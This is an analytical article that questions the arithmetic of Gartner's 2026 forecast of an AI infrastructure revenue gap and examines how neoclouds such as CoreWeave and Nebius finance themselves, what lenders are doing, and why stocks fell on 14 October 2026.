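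Another reconstruction fits nearly as well. The release doesn't give a starting year for "through 2030", and if Gartner began with 2026, the capital spending would be about $7 trillion. A yearly 12% return on that comes to about $1.3 trillion, which would leave $0.2 trillion for financing. The public figures aren't enough to determine which of the two methods Gartner used, if either. Neither method includes running costs.

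Adding financing costs to a 12% ROIC also counts part of the cost of capital twice, unless Gartner adjusted for this in its research note. ROIC measures operating profit before interest, because the invested capital includes money from lenders as well as shareholders. An owner that earns 12% on all its capital can pay its lenders out of that 12%. The double count would make the $8.5 trillion too high, although the missing running costs make it too low.

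### Equipment bought in 2030

Gartner's calculation seems to compare all capital spending through 2030 with all revenue through 2030, although the spending is heaviest at the end. On the illustrative path, nearly half of the $7.5 trillion falls in 2029 and 2030. Data centres bought in those years could earn much of their revenue after 2030, so a shortfall by then wouldn't in itself show that they were a bad investment.

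To earn a 12% ROIC in a given year, an owner needs revenue that covers that year's running costs, depreciation and tax, plus 12% of the capital still invested. The revenue doesn't have to recover the whole purchase price at once. The table below compares this revenue with Gartner's requirement, in trillions of dollars. It assumes a tax rate of 21%, the American federal rate. The last column also assumes that 40% of the spending goes on buildings and power equipment that last twenty years. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

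| Revenue needed through 2030 | Gartner | 12% a year, six-year lives | 12% a year, some assets lasting twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the purchase cost | 7.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Return, including tax or financing | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Power and space | Not mentioned | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Most that Gartner expects owners to get | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Revenue gap | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

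More than half of Gartner's revenue gap therefore comes from its choice of deadline. The rest would remain under an ordinary measure of return, so correcting for the deadline does not refute Gartner's broader claim that revenue will be too low for a 12% return.

The case for the stricter deadline is that owners would still have another $4.5 trillion to $5.4 trillion in purchase costs to recover at the end of 2030, which the last two columns leave out, and would have to earn it in competition with newer chips. Someone who expects AI equipment to lose its value within three or four years has good reason to want the money back early, and Gartner does describe the assets as "rapidly depreciating". But this supports assuming shorter useful lives, not expecting a server to pay for itself in six months.

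### How much AI revenue reaches the owners

Hong reports two figures from Gartner's analysis that seem to contradict the $3.6 trillion. Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion "by 2030", and companies to book no more than 30% of the revenue against the underlying capital investments. But 30% of $4.4 trillion is about $1.3 trillion. For $3.6 trillion to be 30% of AI revenue, the total would have to be $12 trillion.

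The two figures are consistent if $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone and $12 trillion is the total for the whole period. Gartner's May forecast supports this reading. It puts worldwide AI spending, excluding infrastructure, at $0.79 trillion in 2025, $1.16 trillion in 2026 and $1.60 trillion in 2027. Those three years add up to $3.56 trillion, so a six-year total of $4.4 trillion would leave only $0.84 trillion for 2028 through 2030 combined.

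If this spending instead grows by 40% a year after 2027, close to the 38% that Gartner forecasts for 2027, it reaches $4.4 trillion in 2030 and totals about $13.3 trillion over the six years. Gartner's $3.6 trillion would be 27% of that total, which is consistent with "no more than 30%". The categories in the May forecast may not be the same as those in the research note, but the close match suggests that $4.4 trillion is the figure for 2030 alone. A reader who takes it for the six-year total would wrongly conclude that data centre owners get 82% of all AI revenue.

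The share of AI revenue matters as much as the total. The next table applies different shares to $12 trillion of AI revenue and compares the results with Gartner's requirement and with the $5.5 trillion needed for a 12% yearly return on assets that last six years.

| Share reaching data centre owners | Their revenue | Short of $8.5 trillion by | Short of $5.5 trillion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3.6 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
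| 40% | $4.8 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 50% | $6.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion | Nothing |
| 71% | $8.5 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |

Owners would need 71% of all AI revenue to close the gap as Gartner defines it, which is hard to imagine while software firms and consultants also take a share. To earn 12% a year, they would need about 46%. Whether covering the shortfall would take a somewhat larger share of revenue or an entirely different industry therefore depends on which side is right about the deadline.

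A share of 30% looks plausible given what Gartner counts as AI revenue. Services and software make up 87% of the non-infrastructure spending it forecasts for 2027, and AI models make up less than 4%. A consultant who reorganises a company's billing around AI may charge a million dollars and use very little computing. For the share to be larger, customers would have to spend more of their money on running models and less on people who install them.

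The release also divides AI revenue by who makes the sale, a measure that is easy to confuse with this share. Gartner predicts that providers with significant infrastructure will earn less than half of AI revenue, because most companies founded to sell AI own few assets. When Microsoft sells an AI assistant, the whole fee counts as revenue of an infrastructure owner, but some of it pays programmers and salespeople, and only the rest can pay for data centres.

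A start-up without data centres may take $100 from a customer and pay $40 of it to a cloud company. Gartner doesn't say whether its $3.6 trillion includes such payments. If it leaves them out, attributable revenue is too low, though perhaps not by much. Gartner expects annual spending on AI-optimised infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing built for AI, to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. With steady growth, spending over those four years would total about $0.46 trillion.

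A larger omission might be the income that owners earn from AI without selling it. Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, and better choices bring in more advertising revenue. Hong's description of the $4.4 trillion covers software, services and consumer products, and the release refers only to "enterprise and consumer AI revenue". Neither mentions advertising or the savings from a company's use of its own AI. These gains could be most of the return on chips for a company like Meta, but they would not help a neocloud.

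### From a revenue gap to an exposure

Gartner doesn't explain how it gets from a $4.9 trillion revenue gap to a $3.5 trillion exposure. Owners can't write down about $1 trillion of the gap, because it consists of the return and the financing costs, which aren't part of the equipment's price. Subtracting the $3.6 trillion of revenue from the $7.5 trillion of capital spending leaves $3.9 trillion, or $3.4 trillion if the count starts in 2026. Gartner's figure of "more than $3.5 trillion" lies between these results and may come from a similar subtraction.

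Such a subtraction would measure the spending that owners haven't yet recovered, and equipment will keep earning after 2030. Gartner's revenue figures allow a rough estimate of those earnings. Data centre owners would take in about $1.3 trillion in 2030 if they received 30% of $4.4 trillion. Power and space would cost them about $0.2 trillion and six-year depreciation about $1.1 trillion, leaving no profit. If 40% of the spending had gone on assets that last twenty years, the owners' ROIC would be about 5%. Both results are far below 12% and fit Gartner's view that the owners will be in trouble.

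If this equipment lasts six years and each dollar's worth keeps earning what it earned in 2030, the equipment in place at the end of that year would bring in about $4.5 trillion more over its remaining life, after power and space costs. Its carrying amount would be about the same, so the owners as a group would be right at the threshold of the American impairment test. Even a small fall in rents would push them below it.

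If Gartner's revenue forecast came true, though, the write-down would probably be much smaller than its $3.5 trillion exposure figure. A buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $3.6 trillion for that income, so the owners would write off about $0.9 trillion. For a write-down of $3.5 trillion, expected income would have to fall about 70% below the level that Gartner's forecast implies for 2030. This estimate treats all owners as one company. In practice, the strong ones would write off nothing and the weak ones more than the average, so the total could be well above or below $0.9 trillion.

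Gartner's date for the 12% return, the end of 2032 at the earliest, is also ambiguous. It could mean that owners will earn 12% in 2032, or that their total revenue since the start of the boom will have reached the $8.5 trillion by then. The first reading is more natural. The second would require $4.9 trillion in 2031 and 2032 together. Attributable revenue would have to grow by about 49% a year from $1.3 trillion in 2030, and this would still not pay for any equipment bought in those two years.

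### What other analysts calculated

EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* correctly described the gap as "a forecast comparison, not a reported industry loss". Several financial and consulting firms made their own estimates of whether AI investment would pay off. Their methods avoid some of the problems in Gartner's derivation, though the firms were not responding to it.

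Goldman Sachs came to a similarly worrying conclusion using a sounder comparison than Gartner's, because it did not require equipment to pay for itself in the year of purchase. According to 许's article *“超八成新云厂商将出局”！机构警告*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Goldman estimated that six large American technology companies would need about $1.4 trillion in revenue from 2028 to 2030, or $11.6 billion a year for each gigawatt of capacity, to recover what they are spending on computing in 2026 and 2027.

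Under Gartner's forecast, if AI revenue grows by 40% a year after 2027 and owners get 30% of it, they will take in about $2.9 trillion from 2028 to 2030. By Goldman's figure, six companies would need nearly half of that to cover just two years of purchases. The rest would have to cover the other owners' purchases and everything bought from 2028 onwards. As an investment bank, Goldman earns fees when companies raise money, so it has little to gain from scaring investors away from AI.

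Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, used a simpler test than Gartner's 12% hurdle by comparing CoreWeave's return on investment with its borrowing rate. 许 reports his estimate that CoreWeave borrows at about 9% and earns about 1% on what it invests. A company that earns less than its interest rate loses money on every borrowed dollar. But CoreWeave is a fast-growing neocloud, and much of its equipment has only just begun to earn money, so the comparison can't be extended to Amazon or Microsoft. Luria's firm also sells research and trading services to investors, who pay for warnings as well as for recommendations to buy.

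Cooter reports Bain's estimate that spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, and that AI services across the industry would have to bring in more than $6 trillion a year to pay for it. About 25% of AI services revenue would then go towards infrastructure. That is close to Gartner's "no more than 30%" and gives some independent support to the most important number in Gartner's argument. But Bain advises companies on strategy and, like Gartner, can sell its help to worried managers.

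### What AI companies earn so far

OpenAI's recent figures offer evidence for both sides. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In December, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue, the latest pace projected over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing".

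Growth of nearly 200% in a year is far above the roughly 40% that Gartner's forecast requires. It also suggests that Gartner may have underestimated part of the market. In May, after raising its forecast by $6 billion, Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI models to reach $32.6 billion in 2026. By the third quarter, OpenAI alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $40 billion a year. Some of that revenue, such as ChatGPT subscriptions, may belong in another of Gartner's categories, which would weaken the comparison. Two flat months are too few to show that growth has ended.

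OpenAI's $50 billion, however, is only about 4% of the $1.16 trillion that Gartner expects customers to spend on AI other than infrastructure in 2026. For that total to nearly quadruple by 2030, thousands of ordinary software and service companies must also sell far more AI.

Adding up the revenue AI companies report would overstate how much customers pay. If a customer pays an AI lab $100 and the lab pays a cloud company $60 for computing, the two companies report $160 between them. Leaving infrastructure out of the total, as above, avoids most of this double counting. Some remains because a software firm that builds a lab's model into its product includes the lab's fee in its own price.

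The labs also count revenue differently. In October 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, not the widely reported $70 billion. Sources said the higher figure had been adjusted to include the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic does in its accounts. The same business can therefore look 40% larger under another convention, without bringing data centre owners any more money. Anthropic's revenue can't be compared directly with OpenAI's until both are counted the same way.

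OpenAI's loss matters to data centre owners because some of their income comes from OpenAI's investors. Revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion imply that OpenAI's costs were about $21 billion in the quarter. If half of that went on computing, data centre owners received slightly more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. Gartner is right to leave investors' money out of a forecast of what customers will pay, but while that money lasts, data centre owners' revenue may be higher than Gartner's method suggests.

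The same assumption casts doubt on Gartner's forecast for rented AI computing. If computing makes up half of OpenAI's costs, the company would be spending about $42 billion a year on it, nearly two-thirds of the $66 billion that Gartner expects all customers to spend on AI-optimised IaaS in 2027. Either the forecast is too low or it excludes many of the large contracts between labs and cloud companies. If Gartner also excluded those contracts from attributable revenue, the $3.6 trillion is not a maximum.

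Other cloud figures, however, suggest that 30% is a high estimate of the owners' share. Gartner expects worldwide spending on all IaaS, including non-AI services, to grow by 29% to $287 billion in 2026. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast 96% growth for the AI-optimised part. Yet 30% of Gartner's figure for AI revenue in 2026 would be about $350 billion, more than the entire IaaS market. To receive that much, the owners would have to earn a great deal from AI features in their own software. Microsoft and Google might manage this, but a company that only rents out chips has no such software to sell.

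### Whether customers get their money's worth

Hong notes that capital spending of nearly $2 trillion in 2030 would be well over 1% of global GDP, so AI revenue of $4.4 trillion that year would be well over 2%. Companies will pay that much only if AI raises their sales or lowers their costs by more than they spend on it.

The evidence in 2026 that AI revenue could cover the spending was mixed at best. Hong links to an August Fortune article about OpenAI research that found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. The finding is more credible because OpenAI had good reason to hope for the opposite result. AI may still be useful to companies, since a firm can use it to answer customers faster or avoid hiring, and neither necessarily raises revenue per employee in the first year. But a finance director would want better evidence before tripling the AI budget.

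Lovelock, who later helped write the research note behind the October warning, described the same difficulty in May. He said that companies preferred small AI projects with "incremental improvements in efficiency and productivity" and that their technology chiefs struggled to prove the value of their purchases. He still expected 2026 to be the turning point, when companies would begin spending much more. Gartner's revenue forecast therefore already includes a large increase in spending on AI by customers who, according to Gartner, had trouble proving its value.

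Gartner also forecasts that inference will become much cheaper, which makes the outcome even harder to predict. If the cost of a task falls by 90%, customers have to run ten times as many tasks to spend the same amount. They may well do so, since cheaper inference would make uses affordable that nobody would pay for in 2026. But software companies may keep the savings by charging their customers the old price while paying data centre owners a tenth as much for each task.

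## Whether specialised AI cloud companies can stay independent

If cheaper inference lowers the rent on AI chips, neoclouds will suffer most, because renting out chips is nearly their whole business. In its October release, Gartner predicted that over 80% of neoclouds would "cease independent operations" by 2030, citing cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model. According to the text that Gibson reprinted, hyperscalers have other income that could support AI investment for years, whereas neoclouds must soon earn a return on AI computing and the services they sell with it.

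Sommer also expects spending on AI-optimised IaaS to grow too slowly for most providers to recover their investments before chipmakers replace the current generation of AI chips. That is a strict test for neoclouds, because chips still bring in revenue after newer ones arrive, and a neocloud with a five-year fixed-price contract collects the same rent for the full term. His argument applies best to companies that rent out chips by the hour or whose contracts end soon.

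### What counts as losing independence

A neocloud can stop operating independently without going out of business. Gartner's release doesn't define the phrase, and the outcomes it might cover differ greatly for the people involved.

| Outcome | Independence lost? | Customers | Lenders | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger company buys the neocloud | Yes | Service usually continues | The buyer repays or takes over the loans | Receive the purchase price, high or low |
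| Two neoclouds merge | By at least one of them | Service usually continues | The combined company owes them | Own part of the combined company |
| Bankruptcy and reorganisation | Not necessarily | Service may continue | Often take shares in place of loans | Usually lose most or all of their money |
| Bankruptcy and liquidation | Yes | Need a new supplier, unless a buyer keeps the site running | Share the proceeds of the sale | Usually get nothing |

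Gartner's 80% would include a company whose founder sells it to Microsoft at a high price, but might not include one that goes bankrupt, hands its shares to its lenders and continues independently. The prediction is therefore not a failure rate, and Gartner doesn't specify in its release what share of the 80% would be sold and what share would go bankrupt.

Several reports treated Gartner's 80% prediction as a failure rate anyway. Scott's (2026) headline was *Gartner Predicts 80% Of Neocloud Companies Will Collapse By 2030*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*, wrote in Fortune that Gartner expected 80% of neoclouds to stop operating, much as Hart had written. ServerNews ran a headline about evaporation but was more careful in its text, reporting that most neoclouds would leave the market or be absorbed by rivals and that some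 would do well.

A wave of takeovers could also reduce write-downs, even as it fulfilled Gartner's prediction about neoclouds. A buyer generally records the equipment it acquires at fair value, not at the seller's carrying amount. The invented neocloud's servers passed the American impairment test at $60 million, but a buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay only about $50 million and record them at that value. The $10 million difference is never recorded as a write-down, because the seller's shareholders bear it through a lower price.

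### How many neoclouds there are

The prediction that 80% of neoclouds will lose their independence counts companies, so a tiny provider has the same weight as CoreWeave. According to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*, more than 100 neoclouds exist, but only ten to 15 operate at meaningful scale in the United States. If 80 out of 100 lost their independence, the remaining 20 could include all 15 of the larger American ones, or no large neocloud at all. CoreWeave's customers can therefore infer little from the prediction about whether CoreWeave will stay independent.

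McKinsey also explains that there are so many neoclouds partly because they are easier to start than traditional cloud companies, as they don't need the full range of software. Chipmakers also encouraged new neoclouds so that more buyers would compete for their chips, and sometimes became their customers. Many neoclouds rent out similar equipment, so some would probably be sold or close even in a healthy market.

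Still, 80% is a lot by the end of 2030, because about a third of the remaining neoclouds would have to lose their independence each year. New entrants make the count harder to check, since the release doesn't make clear whether they belong in the total. ServerNews reported, for example, that SoftBank was creating a company called SB Neo to enter the American neocloud market. The number of companies could also fall while the business grows. ABI Research, a market research firm, expects neoclouds to run more than 2,200 data centres in 2035, up from 558 in 2025.

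### Gartner's more hopeful forecast in June

Four months before the warning, Gartner (2026) predicted that neoclouds would capture 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. That June prediction concerns revenue and the October one concerns the number of companies, so both can come true. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*. At about 42% annual growth, CoreWeave alone would reach $53 billion in 2030. Twenty surviving companies would reach the same total with average revenue of less than $3 billion each.

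The two predictions fit together best if small neoclouds close or sell to bigger ones. If Amazon bought a large neocloud instead, analysts would probably count the revenue as Amazon's, and the remaining neoclouds would have to win more business to reach 20%.

The reasons behind the predictions are harder to reconcile than the numbers. In June, Enrique Castera, another Gartner analyst, said neoclouds were "offering differentiation" through better performance on AI work, flexible deployment and data sovereignty (keeping data and control of it within one country), often at a lower price. In October, Gartner gave a lack of differentiation as a reason for the neoclouds' decline.

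Castera and Sommer could both be right if Castera was comparing neoclouds with hyperscalers and Sommer was comparing neoclouds with each other. A cheap cluster of Nvidia chips sets a neocloud apart from Amazon, but not from the dozens of others with the same chips. A legal guarantee that foreign courts can't reach a customer's data is harder to copy, so sovereign neoclouds may have better prospects than the 80% figure indicates. Castera counts low prices as an attraction for customers, but they are also part of the cost pressure that Gartner later expected to drive most neoclouds out.

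Gartner's advice to customers also changed emphasis. In June it told technology managers to consider neoclouds as well as the hyperscalers, while managing the financial risk. In October it told product managers to expect far fewer suppliers. A customer who followed both would sign with a neocloud and insist on a right to leave if the company changed owners.

Other forecasts put the neoclouds' revenue in 2030 several times higher.

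| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2026 | AI cloud market, all sellers | $267 billion |
| Gartner, June 2026 | Neoclouds' 20% of that market | About $53 billion |
| Gartner, October 2026 | AI-optimised IaaS, all sellers | $174 billion |
| Synergy Research Group | Neoclouds' revenue | Almost $180 billion |
| ABI Research | Neoclouds' revenue from renting out AI chips | $250 billion |

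Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* gives a forecast more than three times Gartner's, and ABI Research expects neoclouds alone to earn nearly as much as Gartner expects the whole market to earn. Differences that large are probably due to different definitions as well as optimism.

CoreWeave's figures, like OpenAI's costs, suggest that Gartner's forecasts for rented AI computing leave out many large contracts. In August Gartner forecast that customers would spend $42.3 billion on AI-optimised IaaS in 2026, with $23.3 billion going to inference and $19 billion to training. CoreWeave's expected revenue is 31% of that total, and its planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion is nearly as much as the whole market. If Gartner does leave out such contracts, Sommer's argument that IaaS spending will grow too slowly is weakest for the neoclouds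 that depend on them and strongest for the small ones without any.

### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud usually buys its chips with borrowed money. A customer signs a contract for several years of computing, and a lender advances most of the purchase price, with the chips and the contract payments as security. The neocloud repays the loan from those payments. This kind of lending was unfamiliar when CoreWeave began seeking it on a large scale. The Information's *How CoreWeave’s Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning* opens with a meeting in early 2023 at which Steve Schwarzman, chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, and his colleagues debated whether to give the little-known company billions of dollars.

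Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*, used company filings to trace who gets paid. CoreWeave's lender receives 9.12% interest, secured on contracted customer payments. A landlord building for CoreWeave borrowed at 9.875% and must recover that through rent. The customer pays a fixed price. The neocloud's shareholders get what is left of the machines' earnings after everyone else has taken their share.

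An invented example shows how much depends on the length of the contract. A neocloud buys $100 million of servers that last six years. Its owners put in $20 million, and it borrows the other $80 million at 9%, repaid over five years in equal payments of $20.6 million a year. The customer pays $30 million a year, and running costs are $6 million a year. When the contract ends, rents have fallen by 40%, so the servers bring in $18 million a year, or $12 million after running costs.

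| Cash left for the owners | Five-year contract | Three-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Years one to three | $3.4 million a year | $3.4 million a year |
| Years four and five | $3.4 million a year | A shortfall of $8.6 million a year |
| Year six, with the loan repaid | $12 million | $12 million |
| Total, on $20 million invested | $29 million | $5 million |

With the five-year contract, the lender is safe and the owners make a modest profit, nearly all of it in the last year. With the three-year contract, the neocloud still owes $36 million when its customer leaves. A buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $29 million for the remaining three years of income, so no cautious lender would refinance the whole loan against that income. The owners must then put in more money or default, even though the servers still work and bring in three times what they cost to run.

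Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, considers this refinancing problem fatal for many neoclouds. He argues that chips lose value faster than borrowers pay down the loans secured on them, and cites an index of H100 rents that fell by about 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025. A 40% fall is therefore not an extreme assumption. But the index ends at a low point. By March 2026, H100 contract prices had risen by more than a third from their October low, according to Zeoli's figures, and a neocloud whose contracts ended that spring would have had little trouble finding new customers at a better price. Feeley's argument applies to borrowers whose contracts end during a glut, before their loans are due.

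Neoclouds also depend on a few very large buyers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's 2025 IPO prospectus, and CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta. Buyers of that size can bargain hard over renewal, and they may need a neocloud for only a few years. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's cloud business approached a Mississippi power company in April 2023 wanting electricity within about twenty months, but the wait for transformers alone was forty-eight months. Delays like this push hyperscalers to rent from companies that already have power, but they can let the contracts lapse once their own buildings are ready.

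### CoreWeave's results and Nebius's bridge loan

CoreWeave's accounts for 2026 show fast growth, high interest expense and continuing losses. The table's second-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million*, and its third-quarter figures come from the EconoTimes report on that quarter. The backlog is the revenue CoreWeave expects from contracts it has already signed.

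| CoreWeave | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.575 billion | $3.661 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 112% | 168% |
| Net interest expense | $640 million | $846 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Backlog | About $104 billion | About $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave needs revenue to grow faster than interest, and between the two quarters revenue rose by 42% and interest by 32%. The third-quarter loss was also smaller than the interest bill, so the business probably made a small profit before interest, after an operating loss of $49 million in the second quarter. Cape Fear Advisors compare that second-quarter loss with the operating profits of Amazon's and Google's cloud segments, which earned 39.3 and 35.5 cents on each dollar of revenue. They call it the same service, which overstates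 the neocloud's disadvantage, because Amazon and Google also sell storage, databases and software, and CoreWeave pays for many sites before they earn anything. But the gap is about 41 cents on the dollar, large enough that real cost pressure could still account for much of it.

Osmonbekov reported that CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt and $5.5 billion in cash at the end of June, and that it borrowed another $4.2 billion in September. Its second-quarter interest of $640 million is equivalent to about 7% a year on the June debt. That figure probably leaves out some interest on unfinished data centres, so the true average rate is likely to be higher. If CoreWeave had to refinance all of its June debt at the 9.12% it pays on its newer loan, interest would come to about $3.2 billion a year, about $0.7 billion more than at the second-quarter rate.

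CoreWeave's backlog is about ten times its expected revenue for 2026 and is the best evidence that demand won't vanish when a new chip comes out. But CoreWeave still has to build much of the capacity before it can collect the money, and its customers have to be able to pay. OpenAI is one of the largest of those customers, and its operating losses make it fair to ask whether it can pay.

Some customers have begun to help with the building costs. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in advances from customers in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It also spent $7.5 billion more on construction and equipment than its operations brought in, and it expected $9 billion in prepayments. An advance is cheaper than a loan at 9%, but CoreWeave must later deliver computing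 that customers have already paid for. Customers who have paid in advance also have a reason to keep CoreWeave in business, since they could lose their money if it went bankrupt.

Nvidia also has a reason to support neoclouds, because it benefits from having buyers other than the hyperscalers, some of which design their own chips. It paid $2 billion for CoreWeave shares in January 2026, as Cape Fear Advisors note. Support from suppliers and customers makes a neocloud less likely to go bankrupt, but it can also give them influence over its decisions while the company remains formally independent.

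Nebius had a shorter deadline. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes a 364-day bridge loan that Nebius took from the American bank Citi in the autumn. A bridge loan covers a company until it can borrow for longer, and borrowers and investors in the market for riskier corporate bonds were waiting for the American elections in November. Nebius therefore has to find longer-term money within a year, whatever state the market is in. Its revenue was growing even faster than CoreWeave's, and ServerNews reported a 454% rise in 2026. Fast growth makes it easier to find a lender, but it also increases the amount a company needs to borrow.

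### Musk's claim that lenders have stopped lending

Elon Musk took a darker view of the neoclouds than Gartner. On 25 October he wrote on X that for a few weeks debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Osmonbekov reported Musk's prediction that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". Musk was replying to Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who, according to Feeley, owns land with a power supply and had written about disorganised neoclouds and idle computing capacity in 2027.

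Musk competes with the companies he was writing about. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* that SpaceX, his rocket company, owns AI data centres and had just borrowed $40 billion to buy chips for delivery in the first half of 2027. That is more than CoreWeave's entire debt in June. Musk attributed SpaceX's success to its investment-grade credit rating and its income from rocket launches and the satellite internet service Starlink. If neoclouds fail, SpaceX will have fewer rivals for chips and may be able to buy data centres cheaply. But Musk also knows a good deal about what lenders want, because SpaceX has just borrowed from them.

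Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had made a similar but milder statement two days earlier. He told CNBC that there was a "shortage of capital" for AI infrastructure, partly because governments were borrowing so much. Apollo also has a financial interest here, since lenders can charge more when capital is short, and Wheatley cites a Financial Times report that named it as the lead investor in SpaceX's loan.

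Taken literally, Musk's claim was too strong. Citi lent to Nebius, though only for a year, and CoreWeave had borrowed $4.2 billion in September, shortly before the period he described. ServerNews also reported talks on a $5 billion deal between the Pentagon and the neocloud start-up Fluidstack, which would bypass the debt markets. The claim holds up better if it is limited to unsecured borrowing by smaller neoclouds. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reported on 11 November that CoreWeave had no immediate plans to borrow without pledging assets. If even the best-known neocloud stays out of the unsecured debt market, smaller ones without large contracts probably can't use it. According to ServerNews, some data centre landlords had also begun to turn neoclouds away because they preferred financially stable tenants to higher rents.

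A shortage of credit could bankrupt even a neocloud with profitable contracts, if a loan fell due while nobody was lending. Neoclouds could survive the poor returns Gartner warns of for years, as long as lenders stayed generous. The credit shortage Musk described covers a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, and the credit market could recover well before 2030, but Gartner's reasons for expecting poor returns would still apply after that.

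### What the neoclouds and their investors replied

A CoreWeave spokesperson responded to Musk's claim by telling Osmonbekov that the AI cloud market "is not a monolith". The spokesperson said lenders distinguish between speculative capacity and companies with good technology, creditworthy customers, signed contracts and a record of delivering. Osmonbekov's article has no reply from Nebius or IREN.

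CoreWeave's borrowing and backlog support its answer, but that answer doesn't contradict Gartner's forecast. CoreWeave was in effect arguing that it would be among the 20% of neoclouds that Gartner expects to stay independent. If lenders favour a few companies with long contracts from reliable customers, the many small neoclouds without such contracts will struggle to buy new chips, and most of them might well sell or close by 2030.

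Evan Schlossman, a principal at the investment company Neostellar Capital, argued in Edwards (2026) that CoreWeave's critics are wrong and that it can work its way out of debt. Neostellar owns a stake in CoreWeave, so he would lose money if the critics were right. The following month's results gave him some support, since revenue grew faster than interest and CoreWeave raised its forecast. But after seeing the same figures, an analyst whom Dina quotes called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

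In MacroBusiness' *CoreWeave* (2026), the fund manager Damien Klassen argued that CoreWeave's failure would probably do limited damage to the rest of the AI industry, because its data centres would keep operating. This is plausible as long as customers still want the computing power, because lenders who took over a working data centre would earn more by running it or selling it whole than by switching it off.

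Feeley expects the buyers to be companies with strong credit ratings that own power supplies, and to pay more for the sites and grid connections than for the chips. Amazon's experience in Mississippi suggests why. A hyperscaler facing a four-year wait for transformers could save much of that time by buying a neocloud that already has electricity. The hyperscaler might make an offer long before the neocloud ran out of money, and the neocloud's shareholders might be glad to accept.

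## What the fall in share prices on 14 October shows

Investors already doubted whether neoclouds could keep borrowing when Gartner predicted that most neoclouds would lose their independence. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% that day, but investors had been selling AI shares for a week. They also learned that day of high inflation, a negative Barclays report on three hardware makers and further losses on CoreWeave's bonds. 观点新媒体's *Gartner警告3.5万亿美元AI基建或减值 CoreWeave急跌15.46%* (2026) put Gartner's warning and the fall in the same headline, which could lead readers to think that the warning caused the fall.

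### The order of events

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, set a record on 6 October and then fell on five of the next six trading days, according to the Associated Press figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in Axios' *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that semiconductor shares fell on all six days and that several share offerings had been postponed, including one by the Australian data centre operator Firmus. Heavy selling of CoreWeave's bonds began on 13 October.

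The first bad news of 14 October was that inflation had risen to 3.7% (Choe, 2026, *Wall Street stocks fall as inflation hits 3.7%*). Investors concluded that the Federal Reserve was more likely to raise interest rates, which would make borrowing to build data centres more expensive. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly jumped above 5.30%.

Barclays, a British bank, also told clients that day that it no longer recommended buying Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) or NetApp, which sell servers and data storage. *Dell Falls 8% as Barclays Cuts Rating and Target to $574* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Dell was down 8% and HPE 5% by 11.34am in New York. Super Micro Computer, a server maker that Barclays had not downgraded, was down 4%.

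Gartner's release was probably out by 2.30pm in New York on 14 October, when it was midnight in India, because the New Indian Express carried the story that day. It is unclear whether the release came before the American market opened or during trading.

| Company or index | Business | Change on 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | −15.5% |
| Dell | Servers and computers | −11.3% |
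| Nebius | Neocloud | −10.1% |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | −8.8% |
| HPE | Servers | −8.3% |
| NetApp | Data storage | −7.0% |
| Nasdaq composite | Index with many technology companies | −1.9% |
| S&P 500 | Index of large American companies | −1.1% |
| Dow Jones | Index of thirty large American companies | −0.1% |

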